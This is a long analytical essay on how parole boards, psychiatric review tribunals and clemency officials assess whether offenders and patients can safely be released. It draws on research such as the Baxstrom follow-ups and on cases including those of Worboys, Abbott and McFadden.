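*Recidivism and treatment behaviour among high-risk/high-need sexual offenders with psychopathic traits* (2020) followed 117 men for nearly seven years. Men who scored high on psychopathy and had behaved well in treatment did not reoffend significantly more than low scorers. The study could easily have missed a real difference because it divided so few men into several groups, but it does not support the claim that model patients with psychopathic traits are the most dangerous.

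Porter also told Spears that no treatment works for these men, but later evidence does not support so strong a claim. Protective factors are strengths and circumstances that make a new crime less likely. Olver and Riemer, in *High Psychopathy Men with a History of Sexual Offending have Protective Factors*, report that structured ratings of these factors improve predictions for high scorers, and that the factors appear to reduce these men's risk. A board should not ignore everything good in such a man's file, but it should want more evidence of change than a therapist's impression.

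### How far the score depends on who is paying

A PCL-R score is an opinion, and assessors can disagree about it. The evidence comes mainly from American civil commitment cases, in which a state asks a court to confine a sexual offender after his sentence ends. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, cite earlier research in which the state's experts reported much higher scores than the defence's. In one set of 23 Texas cases, agreement between opposing experts was only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. But records from real cases can't show that being paid by one side caused the gap, because lawyers may hire experts who already tend to score high or low.

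In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this question with an experiment. They gave forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on the assessment tools, and in return the experts agreed to review files for pay. Weeks later, the experts met a real lawyer and scored what they believed were genuine cases. All 108 reviewed the same four files, but some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

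Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that an expert picked at random from the prosecution group would give a higher score than one from the other group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference. The effect was stronger for the PCL-R than for the more structured Static-99R, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges*. Not every expert showed the bias, and few seem to have suspected themselves of it. Murrie told Pacific Standard, for *Bias in the Court*, that public employees thought private practitioners would be vulnerable to it, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced experts.

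The experts scored paper files, so no offender could charm them, but their scores still varied with something unrelated to the offender. Most parole hearings don't have experts on opposing sides, and a psychologist who works for the prison service may feel different pressure or none, so 0.85 is not an estimate of the bias in parole reports. But Forde also concluded that the PCL-R, whatever its success in research, is not reliable enough as a risk tool in everyday use.

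Unreliable scoring doesn't by itself explain the Canadian result. Random errors would put some psychopathic men in the non-psychopathic group and some non-psychopathic men in the psychopathic group, which would usually make the difference in release look smaller than it was. Errors connected with release are a bigger problem, because an assessor who reads that a man won parole and then broke its conditions may be readier to call him manipulative. One PCL-R item, the revocation of an earlier conditional release, also adds one or two points for that history. Researchers could avoid the problem by using only scores from before a man's first parole decision and then counting how many of his applications succeeded.

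## Psychiatric review boards: tribunal records and court-ordered releases

A parole board may get a psychologist's report, but a psychiatric review board nearly always hears from a clinician, usually the patient's own psychiatrist. The psychiatric board has to decide whether the patient is still ill and whether his illness still makes him dangerous, but not how much punishment he deserves. A prisoner applying for parole has to explain why he committed a crime and what has changed since, whereas a psychiatric patient has to show that he is well. A patient who is still very ill may sincerely say that he is well.

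### What patients say about their own illness

Psychiatrists use *insight* to mean a patient's awareness of his illness and his need for treatment, whereas parole boards use it to mean an offender's understanding of why he offended. A man who stabbed his neighbour because he believed the neighbour was poisoning his water might tell the tribunal a year later that he no longer believes it. He may have recovered, or he may still believe it and have noticed that patients who say such things stay in hospital. He might instead insist that he was never ill and that the neighbour really did poison the water. An infallible lie detector would expose him if he were hiding the belief but not if he stated it openly, and he would still be ill in both cases.

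A tribunal has a better reason to ask about insight than a parole board has to ask about remorse. A patient who doesn't think he is ill has little reason to keep taking medication once nobody makes him, and some patients become dangerous again without it. But a patient can rehearse an admission of illness as easily as a prisoner can rehearse an apology. Psychiatrists also sometimes get a diagnosis wrong, and a patient who disputes it faces something like the innocent prisoner's dilemma, because they may treat his disagreement as a symptom.

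Hospital staff have an advantage over a parole panel because they see the patient at meals, at night and when somebody provokes him. It is much harder to hide voices or suspicions for months than for an hour. Staff can also use blood tests to check whether he is taking some drugs. But his psychiatrist will give evidence about him, so he has a reason to conceal the symptoms the psychiatrist most needs to know about. In *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior*, the psychologist John Monahan advises clinicians to tell a person why they are examining him, what may follow and who will see the results, because otherwise he may think the interview is part of his treatment. This warning is fair to the patient, but it also gives him more reason to conceal his symptoms.

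### How far courts follow the psychiatrist

Henry Steadman, who worked for New York's Department of Mental Hygiene, reported in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) that judges deciding whether defendants were fit to stand trial agreed with psychiatrists about 90% of the time. Other research had found similar agreement when courts committed people to hospital. Steadman concluded that psychiatrists were in effect making the decisions. The agreement doesn't quite prove this, because a judge and a psychiatrist who read the same alarming file may reach the same view independently. Still, a judge with no medical training and no second expert has little basis for disagreeing.

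Judges sometimes overrule a hospital. Goldstein and Katz, in *Dangerousness and Mental Illness*, describe the case of Edith Hough, whom a court in Washington, DC, found not guilty of murder by reason of insanity in July 1958. Three months later the superintendent of her hospital reported that she had recovered enough for conditional release. The prosecutor objected, and the judge refused to release her after hearing from several psychiatrists.

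Lawyers may also affect these decisions. Steadman cites research in which courts committed significantly fewer patients when a lawyer was present. A lawyer can expose weak medical evidence, though patients who had lawyers may also have had stronger cases.

Monahan's guide recommends that clinicians estimate the probability of violence and leave the decision to judges and legislators. A psychiatrist might say that a patient has a 50% chance of assaulting someone within two weeks, and the court would decide whether that was high enough to detain him. At the time, no American state had specified a threshold. Separating these roles would make it clearer who is responsible for the value judgement, but the court would still depend on the psychiatrist's estimate.

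If tribunals mostly follow psychiatrists, a patient gains more by convincing his psychiatrist than by convincing the tribunal, and the tribunal's accuracy depends largely on the psychiatrist's. Researchers can seldom check a prediction that a patient is dangerous, because the patient usually stays locked up. Two American court rulings made such checks possible because they led to the transfer or release of hundreds of patients whom psychiatrists had wanted to keep in secure hospitals.

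### The Baxstrom patients

Johnnie Baxstrom went to prison in New York for assault, with a maximum sentence of three years. In 1961 the authorities transferred him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison department. His sentence expired that December, but state psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary civil hospital, so he stayed.

Baxstrom had little chance to persuade anybody that he was not ill. According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the state submitted certificates from two physicians, and Dannemora's assistant director testified that Baxstrom was still ill. Baxstrom appeared alone and had a brief opportunity to ask questions. Neither the judge nor the assistant director objected to moving him to a civil hospital, but the judge had no power to order it.

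The Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection by keeping him at Dannemora without a jury trial or a proper review of whether he was dangerous. The state then moved 967 patients from Dannemora and another secure hospital, Matteawan, to 18 civil hospitals. Staff there expected trouble. Monahan (1978) writes in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior* that hospitals set up secure wards and trained staff in judo.

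The patients caused much less trouble than feared. *Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reported that hospitals had already released over 200 of them and certified only seven as too dangerous for a civil hospital. Over four years, 26 of the 967 (2.7%) returned to a secure hospital.

Steadman's team studied 199 of the men, chosen as a sample, and all 47 women more closely. About 20% of this group had a record of assault, in hospital or outside, in the four years after the transfer. Hospitals released 121 of the 246 into the community, where they spent an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them (17%), and courts convicted nine. By Monahan's account, only one conviction was for a violent act. The arrest rate may be slightly too low for the patients as a whole, because women made up 19% of the sample but only 5% of those transferred, and police arrest women much less often than men.

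These results are strong evidence that most of the patients had not needed a secure hospital, but weaker evidence that they could safely have gone home. Half of the sample never left hospital, and civil hospital staff chose which patients to release. If staff had kept back the violent ones, the low arrest rate would partly reflect the staff's judgement. That seems not to have happened on a large scale, because Steadman found that staff released patients with a record of assault almost as often as the others. Release depended more on whether somebody outside the hospital had kept up an interest in the patient.

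The patients also had an average age of 47 and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals. Steadman warned that they were not typical of new patients. He was then studying 540 men whom courts had found unfit to stand trial, and their average age was 30.

Psychiatrists also had not necessarily made a fresh prediction about each Baxstrom patient. Steadman treats their continued detention as an implicit forecast of danger, but a hospital may also keep someone for years because nobody has examined his case carefully. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Close Farview 40000 citizens said No* gives the example of Donald Watkins, who spent 23 years in Farview, a secure hospital in Pennsylvania. According to the lawyer negotiating his release, a state official openly agreed that Watkins had no legal or psychiatric problem requiring him to be there.

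Steadman compared the Baxstrom patients with 359 people whom psychiatrists had approved for the same transfer in the previous two years. Afterwards, 6% of the approved patients had a record of assault, compared with 20% of the Baxstrom group. Among those released, police arrested 12% of the approved patients and 17% of the Baxstrom patients. Psychiatrists may have had some ability to identify the safer patients, but the approved men were ten years older on average, which could explain much of the difference. It is clearer that the psychiatrists overestimated how common violence would be, as English parole board members later did with reconviction.

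### Dixon and other releases against advice

The Baxstrom ruling prompted a similar case in Pennsylvania. In *Dixon v. Attorney General of Commonwealth of Pa* (Judge Biggs, 1971), seven Farview patients sued on behalf of others in their position. The federal court ruled that Pennsylvania's procedure for committing people on the word of two doctors was unconstitutional (Brunetti, 1972, *Mental Health*). Researchers followed 438 of the patients after their release and, according to Monahan, found that 14% had injured someone else within four years.

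The Dixon figure suggests that most of these patients were not violent, but it doesn't show whether psychiatrists could tell the violent ones from the rest. Monahan describes three studies that tested this by including people whom assessors considered safe. In the study by Kozol and his colleagues, at least two psychiatrists, two psychologists and a social worker examined each offender. At Patuxent, a Maryland institution, courts released 286 people against the staff's advice and 135 on the staff's recommendation. In New York, two psychiatrists judged whether each defendant unfit for trial was dangerous.

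| Group and follow-up | What counted as harm | Among those judged dangerous | Among those judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozol's offenders, 5 years | Serious assault | 34.7% | 8% |
| Patuxent patients, 3 years | Any new offence | 39% or 46% | 7% |
| New York defendants, 3 years | Arrest for a violent crime | 14% | 16% |

The 7% reoffending rate that makes the Patuxent staff's judgment look impressive is for people who also continued treatment as outpatients on parole. Among those released against staff advice, 46% reoffended if they left directly and 39% if they had some conditional release first. Treatment and supervision may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

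Kozol's team also seems to have known something useful, since the people it considered dangerous were about four times as likely as the others to commit a serious assault. But about two-thirds of them were not caught committing one within five years, and Monahan emphasises those false alarms. A tribunal choosing which of two patients to release first might care more about the fourfold difference.

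The New York result is much worse for psychiatrists, because they had explicitly judged whether each defendant was dangerous and their judgements did not predict violent arrests at all. In hospital, 42% of the defendants they considered dangerous were assaultive, compared with 36% of the others, but the difference was not significant. Hospitals may have treated or supervised the "dangerous" group differently, which could have hidden a real difference in risk, but these figures don't show that the psychiatrists had identified one.

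*Evaluation and Follow-up of State Hospital Patients Who Had Sanity Hearings*, a much smaller study, traced 73 patients, including some who left without anyone judging them ready. The court released 26 patients, of whom 44% adjusted satisfactorily. The hospital later discharged ten of the others, and three of those did well. Another 12 ran away, and five of them did well. The hospital's choices show no obvious advantage over the patients' own decisions to leave, but with numbers this small, the hospital may have chosen better than these results suggest.

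Official records may make all these patients look safer than they were. Jacoby, who helped follow up the Dixon patients, points out in *Dangerousness of the Mentally Ill* that when a disturbed former patient is violent, police may take him back to hospital instead of arresting him. He adds that former patients often spend part of the follow-up period back in hospital, where they have little chance to commit crimes that police would record. In a study of military veterans, correcting for time in hospital or jail raised the annual arrest rate by 48%. These problems affect the Baxstrom arrest figures more than the Dixon figure, which counted injurious behaviour.

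Not all groups of psychiatric patients have low arrest rates after release. *Follow-up after Release of Insanity Acquittees, Mentally Disordered Offenders, and Convicted Felons* reports that police rearrested 54.3% of people acquitted by reason of insanity within five years, compared with 65.4% of a control group of prisoners. Mentally disordered offenders transferred from prison had the highest rate, at 73.3%. These figures include arrests for any crime, and five years is much longer than the Baxstrom patients spent outside, but they are a good reason not to apply the 17% figure to everyone in a secure hospital.

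In the Baxstrom data, the best predictors of violence were in the patients' files. Monahan reports that of 20 patients arrested for a violent crime after release, 17 were under 50 and scored at least 5 on a 15-point scale based on criminal history. But for every patient fitting that description who proved dangerous, at least two others did not, so predicting that no patient would be violent would have produced the fewest errors. A tribunal may reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack, but it should know how many false alarms to expect.

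### Letting patients out by stages

A tribunal can rely less on prediction if a patient can gain freedom in stages. He may first walk in the hospital grounds, then go into town with a nurse, and later go alone. If that goes well, he can live outside the hospital under conditions, returning if he breaks them. Whether he comes back on time, or stays sober when he has money, is better evidence than his promise to do so.

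*Differences Between Readmitted and Non-readmitted Women in an Italian Forensic Unit* (Rossetto, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) describes the conditions an Italian judge can set when releasing a patient. The judge can order the patient to take medication, cooperate with mental health services and live at a particular address. The order may also set a curfew or forbid the patient to use drugs or meet people who have committed crimes. If the patient breaks the conditions, the court can send them back.

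Oregon's Psychiatric Security Review Board is responsible for people acquitted by reason of insanity and monitors them after they leave hospital on conditional release. Bloom, Williams and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Treatment of Insanity Acquittees in the Community*, studied the largest community treatment agency in this system. The agency treated 91 of the board's clients, and the board revoked conditional release for 51% of them, most often for not complying with treatment. The researchers counted only 11 crimes during the study, four of them felonies.

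Results from Wisconsin were similar. Rossetto and colleagues describe a study of 76 women who left hospital there on conditional release, more than half of them after an insanity acquittal for a violent offence. Over three to seven years, 68.4% kept their release, and none of the others lost it because of a violent offence. Michael Vitacco, who led the study, has since reported a similar pattern. According to Medical Xpress' *Conditional release programs often work for criminally insane* (2018), people typically return to hospital because their mental health declines or they break a rule, such as a ban on alcohol, rather than because they commit a crime.

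It is hard to say how many crimes these recalls prevent. When a patient stops taking his medication and goes back to hospital within days, nobody finds out what he would have done outside. Oregon's figures could mean that quick recall stopped a great deal of violence, or that the board recalled dozens of people who would have hurt no one. Parole refusals involve the same uncertainty, except that the recalled patient has at least done something to cause concern.

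Conditional release does better in some comparisons. Rossetto and colleagues cite a two-year Swedish study of mentally disordered male offenders who were in forensic hospitals, in prison or serving sentences outside prison. Only the men conditionally released from a forensic hospital had significantly lower rates of reoffending. The level of supervision also predicted success better than the men's individual characteristics did. The men were not randomly assigned, so the lower rate might partly reflect who was eligible for conditional release.

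A review of 12,056 patients discharged from secure hospitals in ten countries found a reoffending rate of about 4.5 per 100 patients per year after discharge. It did not separate staged releases from others, so it can't show how much staged release affected that rate. Canada's review boards can also discharge patients on conditions. A fair comparison with Oregon would have to account for which patients each system accepts and how readily it recalls them.

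Knowing how a patient behaves outside the hospital may be especially useful because assessments made inside it predict this poorly. In a New York study of 142 people who had left a forensic hospital after an insanity acquittal, courts recommitted 40. Researchers scored the patients on the HCR-20, a structured list of risk factors. Scores for a patient's history were associated with recommitment, but scores for his current state and future circumstances, which depend more on what he tells clinicians, were not. The hospital had presumably released people who seemed well, though, so their scores on those two parts may have been too similar to predict much.

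### Good behaviour under watch

A patient can also give a false impression outside hospital. He knows that a positive drug test could send him back, so he may stay sober only until his supervision ends. He may also drink between tests and tell his supervisor he is fine, so the supervisor is again relying on his word.

Staged release is harder to exploit than a hearing. A man who pretends to be reliable for five years has to keep his appointments and leave people alone all that time, so the public is safer whatever his motive. He also can't easily postpone a psychotic relapse until supervision ends. After that, his record is a less reliable guide to how he will behave, particularly if supervision was the main thing keeping him sober.

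A good record can also mislead a tribunal when nobody is pretending, because precautions may prevent the behaviour that would have revealed the risk. *A Prospective Cohort Study of Absconsion Incidents in Forensic Psychiatric Settings* (Cullen, Jewell and colleagues, 2015) followed 135 patients in secure wards in south London for two years. Twenty-seven absconded, mostly by failing to return from leave. Seven of the 17 patients recorded as having suspected but unconfirmed psychopathy absconded, but none of the 13 whose psychopathy a formal assessment had confirmed did so.

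Cullen and colleagues suggest that staff gave the confirmed group less leave, and so fewer chances to abscond. The same explanation may account for why only about 11% of patients who had recently been physically violent absconded, compared with 40% of those who had only been verbally aggressive. If that is right, a tribunal that relaxed the confirmed patients' restrictions because of their clean records would be removing the reason the records were clean.

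But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Neither psychopathy result was statistically significant, and if every patient had the same 20% chance of absconding, a group of 13 would have no absconders about one time in 18. The leave records don't clearly support it either. Of the patients who had no leave outside the hospital grounds at the start, 20% absconded, compared with 17% of those who could go into the community alone. But staff could change a patient's leave during the next two years, so his leave at the start may not reflect his later chances to abscond. A better test would record how much leave each patient had throughout the study and count how often he absconded per day that he had the chance.

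## Clemency and the cases in which a persuasive prisoner was freed

A psychiatric tribunal must discharge a patient who no longer meets the test for detention, but a governor or president never has to grant clemency. Clemency usually has no fixed test, the official may decide without giving reasons, and much of the case for an applicant can come from supporters who have never had to assess anyone's risk. This makes it, in law, the kind of release most open to persuasion, although it is so rare that most applicants do not receive it.

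### How clemency works

In the United States, the president can grant clemency for federal crimes, and governors usually hold that power for state crimes. A *pardon* removes some or all of the consequences of a conviction. A *commutation* reduces the sentence, and for many people serving life without parole it is the only way to be released.

Clemency isn't always one person's decision. Hugo Bedau cites a 1989 count of the 37 states that then had the death penalty. The governor had the final say in 22 of them and needed another body's agreement in 11. In the other four, a board of pardons decided alone.

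Horowitz, in *Mercy and the Construction of Social Control*, studied commutation in four states that differ in region, politics and imprisonment rate. She watched hearings and collected nearly 250 transcripts and recordings of others. In all four states a board hears the applicant and advises the governor. Governors seldom grant clemency against a board's advice, but they often refuse people the board supports. These are her figures for 2016:

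| State | Board vote needed | Hearings | Supported by the board | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Unanimous | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Louisiana | Majority | 178 | 29 | 6 |
| Pennsylvania | Unanimous | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Washington | Majority | 13 | 6 | 5 |

A governor may take years to decide, so the last two columns don't necessarily describe the same people. Pennsylvania and Washington pick a few applicants to hear, whereas Louisiana screens applicants mainly by fixed rules on time served and conduct. Pennsylvania's board interviews the applicant in private. At the public hearing, a prison official answers questions on the applicant's behalf, and the members then vote, generally without giving reasons.

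### Which accounts succeed

Two Iowa applicants, whom Horowitz calls Shelby and Jordan, had each served 26 years for a murder in which they said someone else took the lead. Shelby had helped an abusive partner. She told the board that she had thought herself innocent for years, but now felt as guilty as he was and believed she deserved prison. The board supported her. Jordan, who had joined a burglary that ended in a killing, said he was the only one still being punished for it, because one accomplice had made a plea deal and the actual killer had been acquitted. A board member replied that he had arrived leaning towards yes, but that Jordan's attitude had changed his mind.

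Jordan's complaint about his sentence may have been accurate, and a board can learn little from it about whether he would commit another crime. The same member also held it against him that he had got away and called nobody while the victim took about five hours to bleed to death, which is a better reason to doubt him than the complaint.

A Pennsylvania man whom Horowitz calls Reginald applied for clemency after serving more than 39 years for shooting someone who had come to his home and struck him. The prison supported him, and two of the victim's sisters begged the board to let him go, but two members voted no and the application failed. Horowitz learned from people in the board's office that the two members had voted no because Reginald had claimed self-defence in a failed appeal, which they took as a refusal to accept responsibility.

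Horowitz writes that applicants who say they are innocent are "destined for denial", so the innocent prisoner's dilemma applies to clemency as well as parole. The words that help are harder to identify. Walter, whom the Louisiana board supported, spoke of facing eternal shame for killing his mother-in-law, but he had also spent 29 years in prison without an infraction, and the victim's granddaughter supported him. Many applicants with worse records also expressed remorse, and boards usually found it inadequate.

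In another Louisiana case, the members muted their microphones so the applicant couldn't hear and agreed to refuse him over a disciplinary report from just under a year earlier. One said he would vote yes anyway, "to give him hope". Back on the record, the board cited the man's high risk to society and the prosecutor's opposition. A member then told Horowitz that he was ready for release but that the board couldn't ignore his disciplinary record. This is a single incident, but a warning for any study that relies on the reasons boards give in public.

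Horowitz concludes that officials use the hope of mercy to make prisoners obey and accept their punishment as just. Some officials confirmed the part about obedience, including Pennsylvania's chair, who told her that hope was critical to a safe prison. But a board that only feared releasing a dangerous man would also ask for good conduct and remorse, so most of the hearings fit either explanation. She did not follow people after their release, so her study can't show whether the applicants whose accounts were approved were safer than the others.

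### Who receives mercy

*Consistency and Compensation in Mercy*, a statistical study, found that commutation was most likely for applicants who were white, were female and had less violent records. States with harsher punishment also commuted more sentences. A preference for less violent records could reflect concern about risk, but race shouldn't matter to a board that judges applicants on their merits.

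Applicants for federal pardons may depend heavily on staff they never meet. George W. Bush followed the recommendations of the Justice Department's pardon office in nearly every case, according to The Society Pages' *Racial Bias in Presidential Pardons* (2013). The office had wide latitude to judge such things as applicants' "attitude" and the stability of their marriages and finances. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Pardons* describes a random sample of nearly 500 of the 1,918 people whose applications Bush decided. White applicants were nearly four times as likely to succeed as minority applicants, after controls for factors such as sentence, marital status and time since the crime. None of the 62 black applicants in the sample got a pardon.

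The Root's *Whites More Likely to Get Presidential Pardons* reports that the same investigation found a letter from a member of Congress or another notable figure could triple an applicant's chances. Well-connected people may also submit stronger applications, so the letters may not have caused the whole difference. Even so, a senator's letter is poor evidence of an applicant's character if the senator knows him only as a donor's friend.

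The Justice Department commissioned a follow-up, *Statistical Analysis of Presidential Pardons* (Pace, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), which used the office's own files, including much that reporters could not see. Applicants who pass the technical checks face subjective questions, such as whether they genuinely want forgiveness. The team had to stop after 287 files, about a quarter of its target, and only 44 of them ended in a pardon. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of race, or of a convincing letter, from everything else in a file. Over the whole period studied, about 5.6% of petitions succeeded.

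### Prisoners with famous supporters

The best-known failures of clemency and parole each involve one man and the people who believed him. Such a case can show how a mistake happened, but not how common it is. The public hears about the prisoner who kills somebody after a novelist helps free him, while nobody investigates the releases that go well.

Edgar Smith was on death row in New Jersey for the 1957 murder of 15-year-old Victoria Zielinski when he began writing to William F. Buckley, the conservative editor. Buckley came to believe he was innocent, published an article about him and helped pay for his lawyers. Smith's own book, *Brief Against Death*, won him more supporters. His release became possible when a court ruled that the police had obtained his statement improperly. In 1971, rather than face a new trial, he admitted the killing in court, was sentenced to time served and left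 prison the same day. He then told Buckley's television audience that the admission had been a formality. In 1976 he kidnapped and stabbed a woman in California, who survived. At his trial for that attack, he said that he had killed Zielinski.

Buckley knew Smith mainly through Smith's letters and legal arguments, which could be excellent whether or not he was guilty. A flaw in the police interview had no bearing on how dangerous Smith was. He got his lawyers by being persuasive, but equally good lawyers who thought he was guilty might have won the same ruling.

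The evidence that Jack Henry Abbott was dangerous was easy to see. He had killed another prisoner in Utah, and his letters to the novelist Norman Mailer, published as *In the Belly of the Beast*, describe in detail how a man stabs someone to death. Mailer told the parole authorities that Abbott was an important writer and offered him work. Abbott moved to a halfway house in New York in June 1981. Six weeks later he stabbed a young waiter, Richard Adan, to death after an argument about using a restaurant's toilet. Mailer was well qualified to judge Abbott's writing, and a board can check a job offer, which may well reduce risk for most prisoners. But neither the talent nor the job was evidence of what Abbott would do when he felt insulted.

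Maurice Clemmons persuaded a governor directly. Arkansas courts had given him sentences totaling about 100 years for robberies and burglaries he committed as a teenager. In his petition, he wrote that he came from a Christian family, had fallen in with the wrong crowd and had since changed. A judge supported him and prosecutors objected. In 2000, Governor Mike Huckabee cited Clemmons's youth at the time of the crimes and commuted his sentence, making him eligible for parole. In 2009, Clemmons shot and killed four police officers in Washington State.

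The murders came nine years after the commutation. In that time Clemmons went back to prison, Arkansas paroled him again, and a Washington court let him out on bail while he faced a charge of raping a child. Those later decision-makers knew more about him than Huckabee had. The petition's main point was also true, since he had been very young and his sentence was extraordinarily long. A governor who wanted to correct excessive sentences would have found the petition persuasive even without its claims about his character.

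### John Worboys and the questions nobody asked

In the cases above, outsiders can only guess how the decision-makers reasoned. In the case of John Worboys, a London taxi driver, the High Court examined the parole panel's papers and the chair's notes. *DSD & NBV v Parole Board & ors* (Leveson, Jay and Garnham, 2018) sets out what information the panel had, what it lacked and what questions it asked.

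A jury convicted Worboys in 2009 of 19 offences against 12 women, most of whom he had drugged in his cab. For six years he insisted he was innocent. In May 2015, nine months before he became eligible for release, he admitted the offences. He told a psychologist that he had always felt guilty and that he no longer expected to overturn his convictions. He then completed a treatment programme for sexual offenders.

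By the hearing in November 2017, three psychologists had rated his risk of sexual offending as low. His solicitors had hired two of them and had used the third before. His actuarial score was also low, partly because he had no earlier convictions. Prison and probation staff opposed release, and some had warned that he managed the impression he made on others. The panel directed his release, although his lawyers had asked only for a move to an open prison and his own diary suggested that he expected to get out some years later.

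Its letter to Worboys praised him for taking full responsibility and for learning to be "open and honest with professionals". It noted that his account matched what he had said in treatment and to assessors. But every version came from Worboys himself, and they were not fully consistent. He told one psychologist that he had offered passengers drinks in December 2005 without offending. Weeks later, he told another that he had committed his first offence in December 2005.

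Worboys gave evidence for about 50 minutes. The judges found no sign in the notes that anyone had tested his credibility or asked about the conflicting dates or whether he had other victims. Yet the file contained repeated references to more than 80 potential victims.

The panel lacked much of the evidence that could have tested Worboys's account. It had no police report, no copy of the prosecution's opening speech and not even the sentencing judge's remarks, which the rules required. It also hadn't obtained a 2014 civil judgment, which found that he had committed more than 105 rapes and sexual assaults, starting years earlier than he claimed. One woman had reported an attack in May 2003, which, if true, contradicted his claim that a break-up in 2005 had led him to offend. He also said he had used the sedative Nytol only once, but police had found strips of it in his car and traces of its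 active ingredient in a sample from that woman. With this evidence, the panel could have asked him how often he used Nytol before revealing what police had found.

The judges quashed Worboys's release because they found it irrational that the panel hadn't sought more evidence when so much in the file gave reason to doubt him. They called the panel's decision surprising and concerning and said they would have asked more questions themselves, but held that a rational panel could have reached it on the papers it had. Clarke (2018), in *The Worboys Parole Board Decision*, agrees with the outcome but calls some of the reasoning "tortured". Still, it makes practical sense to rule on the missing evidence rather than on the panel's belief in him, since a court can check whether a panel sent for the police report more reliably than it can judge whether the panel should have found a man sincere.

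In November 2018, *John Radford* (ObiterJ, 2018) noted that a fresh review had kept Worboys, who had adopted that name, in prison. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to drugging four more women, which showed that he had not been open about his past. We can't know whether he would have attacked anyone after release, because he was never released. One of the psychologists told the High Court that taking full responsibility is not linked to lower reoffending, and research on denial among sexual offenders mostly supports this. The hidden offences still mattered because the psychologists had based their estimates on a much shorter and smaller series of crimes.

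### The people boards did not believe

Andrew Malkinson was in an English prison for a rape he had not committed while Worboys was preparing for his hearing. Malkinson had a life sentence with a minimum term of about seven years, but he served 17, maintaining his innocence throughout. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2023 after DNA pointed to another man. Worboys, who admitted only part of what he had done, won a release direction less than ten years after his arrest. Malkinson's panels had no DNA result and had to treat him as guilty, so they may have acted reasonably on what they knew. But a system that rewards admissions will tend to hold innocent prisoners too long and approve the release of guilty ones too soon.

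A Texas jury convicted Timothy Cole of raping a fellow student. He would not admit guilt to win parole, and he died in prison in 1999. Another prisoner had already written to the authorities confessing to the rape, and a DNA test later confirmed his guilt. Many crimes leave no DNA, and this mistake, like the one in Thomas Doswell's case in Pennsylvania, came to light only because testable evidence survived.

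Other applicants admit their guilt, or are presumed guilty, and ask for mercy because they have changed, which no laboratory test can confirm. Officials treated that claim very differently in two cases that ended in execution. Karla Faye Tucker killed two people with a pickaxe in Texas in 1983. She admitted it, became a devout Christian in prison and impressed many who met her. Pope John Paul II and the television evangelist Pat Robertson asked for her life to be spared. The state's board rejected clemency with no votes in her favour. Governor George W. Bush declined to delay the execution, saying that judgments about the heart and soul of someone on death row were best left to a higher authority. Texas executed her in 1998.

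Stanley Williams, a founder of the Crips gang, was on California's death row for four murders. He had written children's books against gangs, and his supporters presented this as proof of redemption. But he said he had not committed the murders. In 2005 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger refused clemency, reasoning that there could be no redemption without an apology for the killings.

Tucker had made the apology that Schwarzenegger found missing, and she was executed anyway. Bush's position avoids the risk of being fooled, but it means that sincere change can't help the applicant. Change can help under Schwarzenegger's position, though an innocent man could never meet his condition. Neither governor had to predict much, since clemency would have left both prisoners serving life sentences.

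Tucker's failure is the more typical outcome. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Why Executive Officials Grant Clemency* finds that condemned prisoners often offer evidence of remorse and rehabilitation, but officials more often cite an excessive sentence, possible innocence or mental disability when they grant clemency. In *Merciful Justice*, Acker, Harmon and Rivera examined the reasons New York's governors gave for commuting 159 death sentences between 1920 and 1970, and concluded that mercy explained few of the commutations. Officials may be moved by remorse but record a safer reason. If their stated reasons are accurate, though, they suggest that doubts about the case save more condemned prisoners than displays of change do.

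### How one release changed Pennsylvania's rule

Reginald McFadden was serving life in Pennsylvania for a murder committed in 1969. The Board of Pardons voted four to one to recommend commutation, and he left prison in 1994. Within about three months he had killed two people in New York and kidnapped and raped a third. Lieutenant Governor Mark Singel, who had voted for commutation, was running for governor at the time and lost. In 1997 the state's voters amended the constitution so that a life sentence could be commuted only if all five board members agreed.

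The new rule would have stopped McFadden, but it would also stop many other people. Suppose each of five members, deciding independently, would support a certain kind of applicant 80% of the time. About 94% of such applicants would succeed under majority voting, but only about 33% would if the vote had to be unanimous. A single dissent would block an applicant whether the member had noticed something alarming or was worried about the next election.

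Commutations did collapse. Governor Robert Casey, who signed McFadden's, approved 27 for life prisoners in eight years, and his successors approved six in the next 20 years. Horowitz reports that only eight of the 687 applications made between 2003 and 2017 led to a hearing. But the amendment can't be the whole cause. Milton Shapp had commuted about 250 life sentences in the 1970s and Dick Thornburgh only seven in the 1980s, so most of the decline came before McFadden's release. Governor Tom Wolf later granted more than 50 commutations with the unanimity rule still in force. The board's membership and its members' fears mattered at least as much as the number of votes required.

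William Smith's case shows how the rule affected a strong applicant. He had served nearly 45 years for a murder committed during a robbery in which he drove the car. He had gone decades without a disciplinary report, and the prison trusted him enough to let him travel to other states with its band. The board refused him by one vote in 2012. He then had a stroke that left him in a wheelchair and unable to speak clearly, and the board again refused him by one vote. A local reporter named the member responsible, Josh Shapiro, who was then attorney general and had ambitions for higher office. Six months later, Shapiro asked the board to reconsider, obtained a supporting letter from the district attorney's office and voted yes. Smith's record had hardly changed between Shapiro's two votes, and the stroke had made it harder for him to argue his case.

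## Structured risk tools and the applicant's influence on them

Structured risk tools rely heavily on facts an applicant can't change, such as his past convictions. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, reported on 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. For each of 21 factors, including the type of offence, the man's work record and his age at parole, he worked out how often men in each category had violated parole. A man got one point for every factor on which men in his category had done better than average. Of the men with at least 16 points, 1.5% had violated parole, compared with 76% of those with four or fewer.

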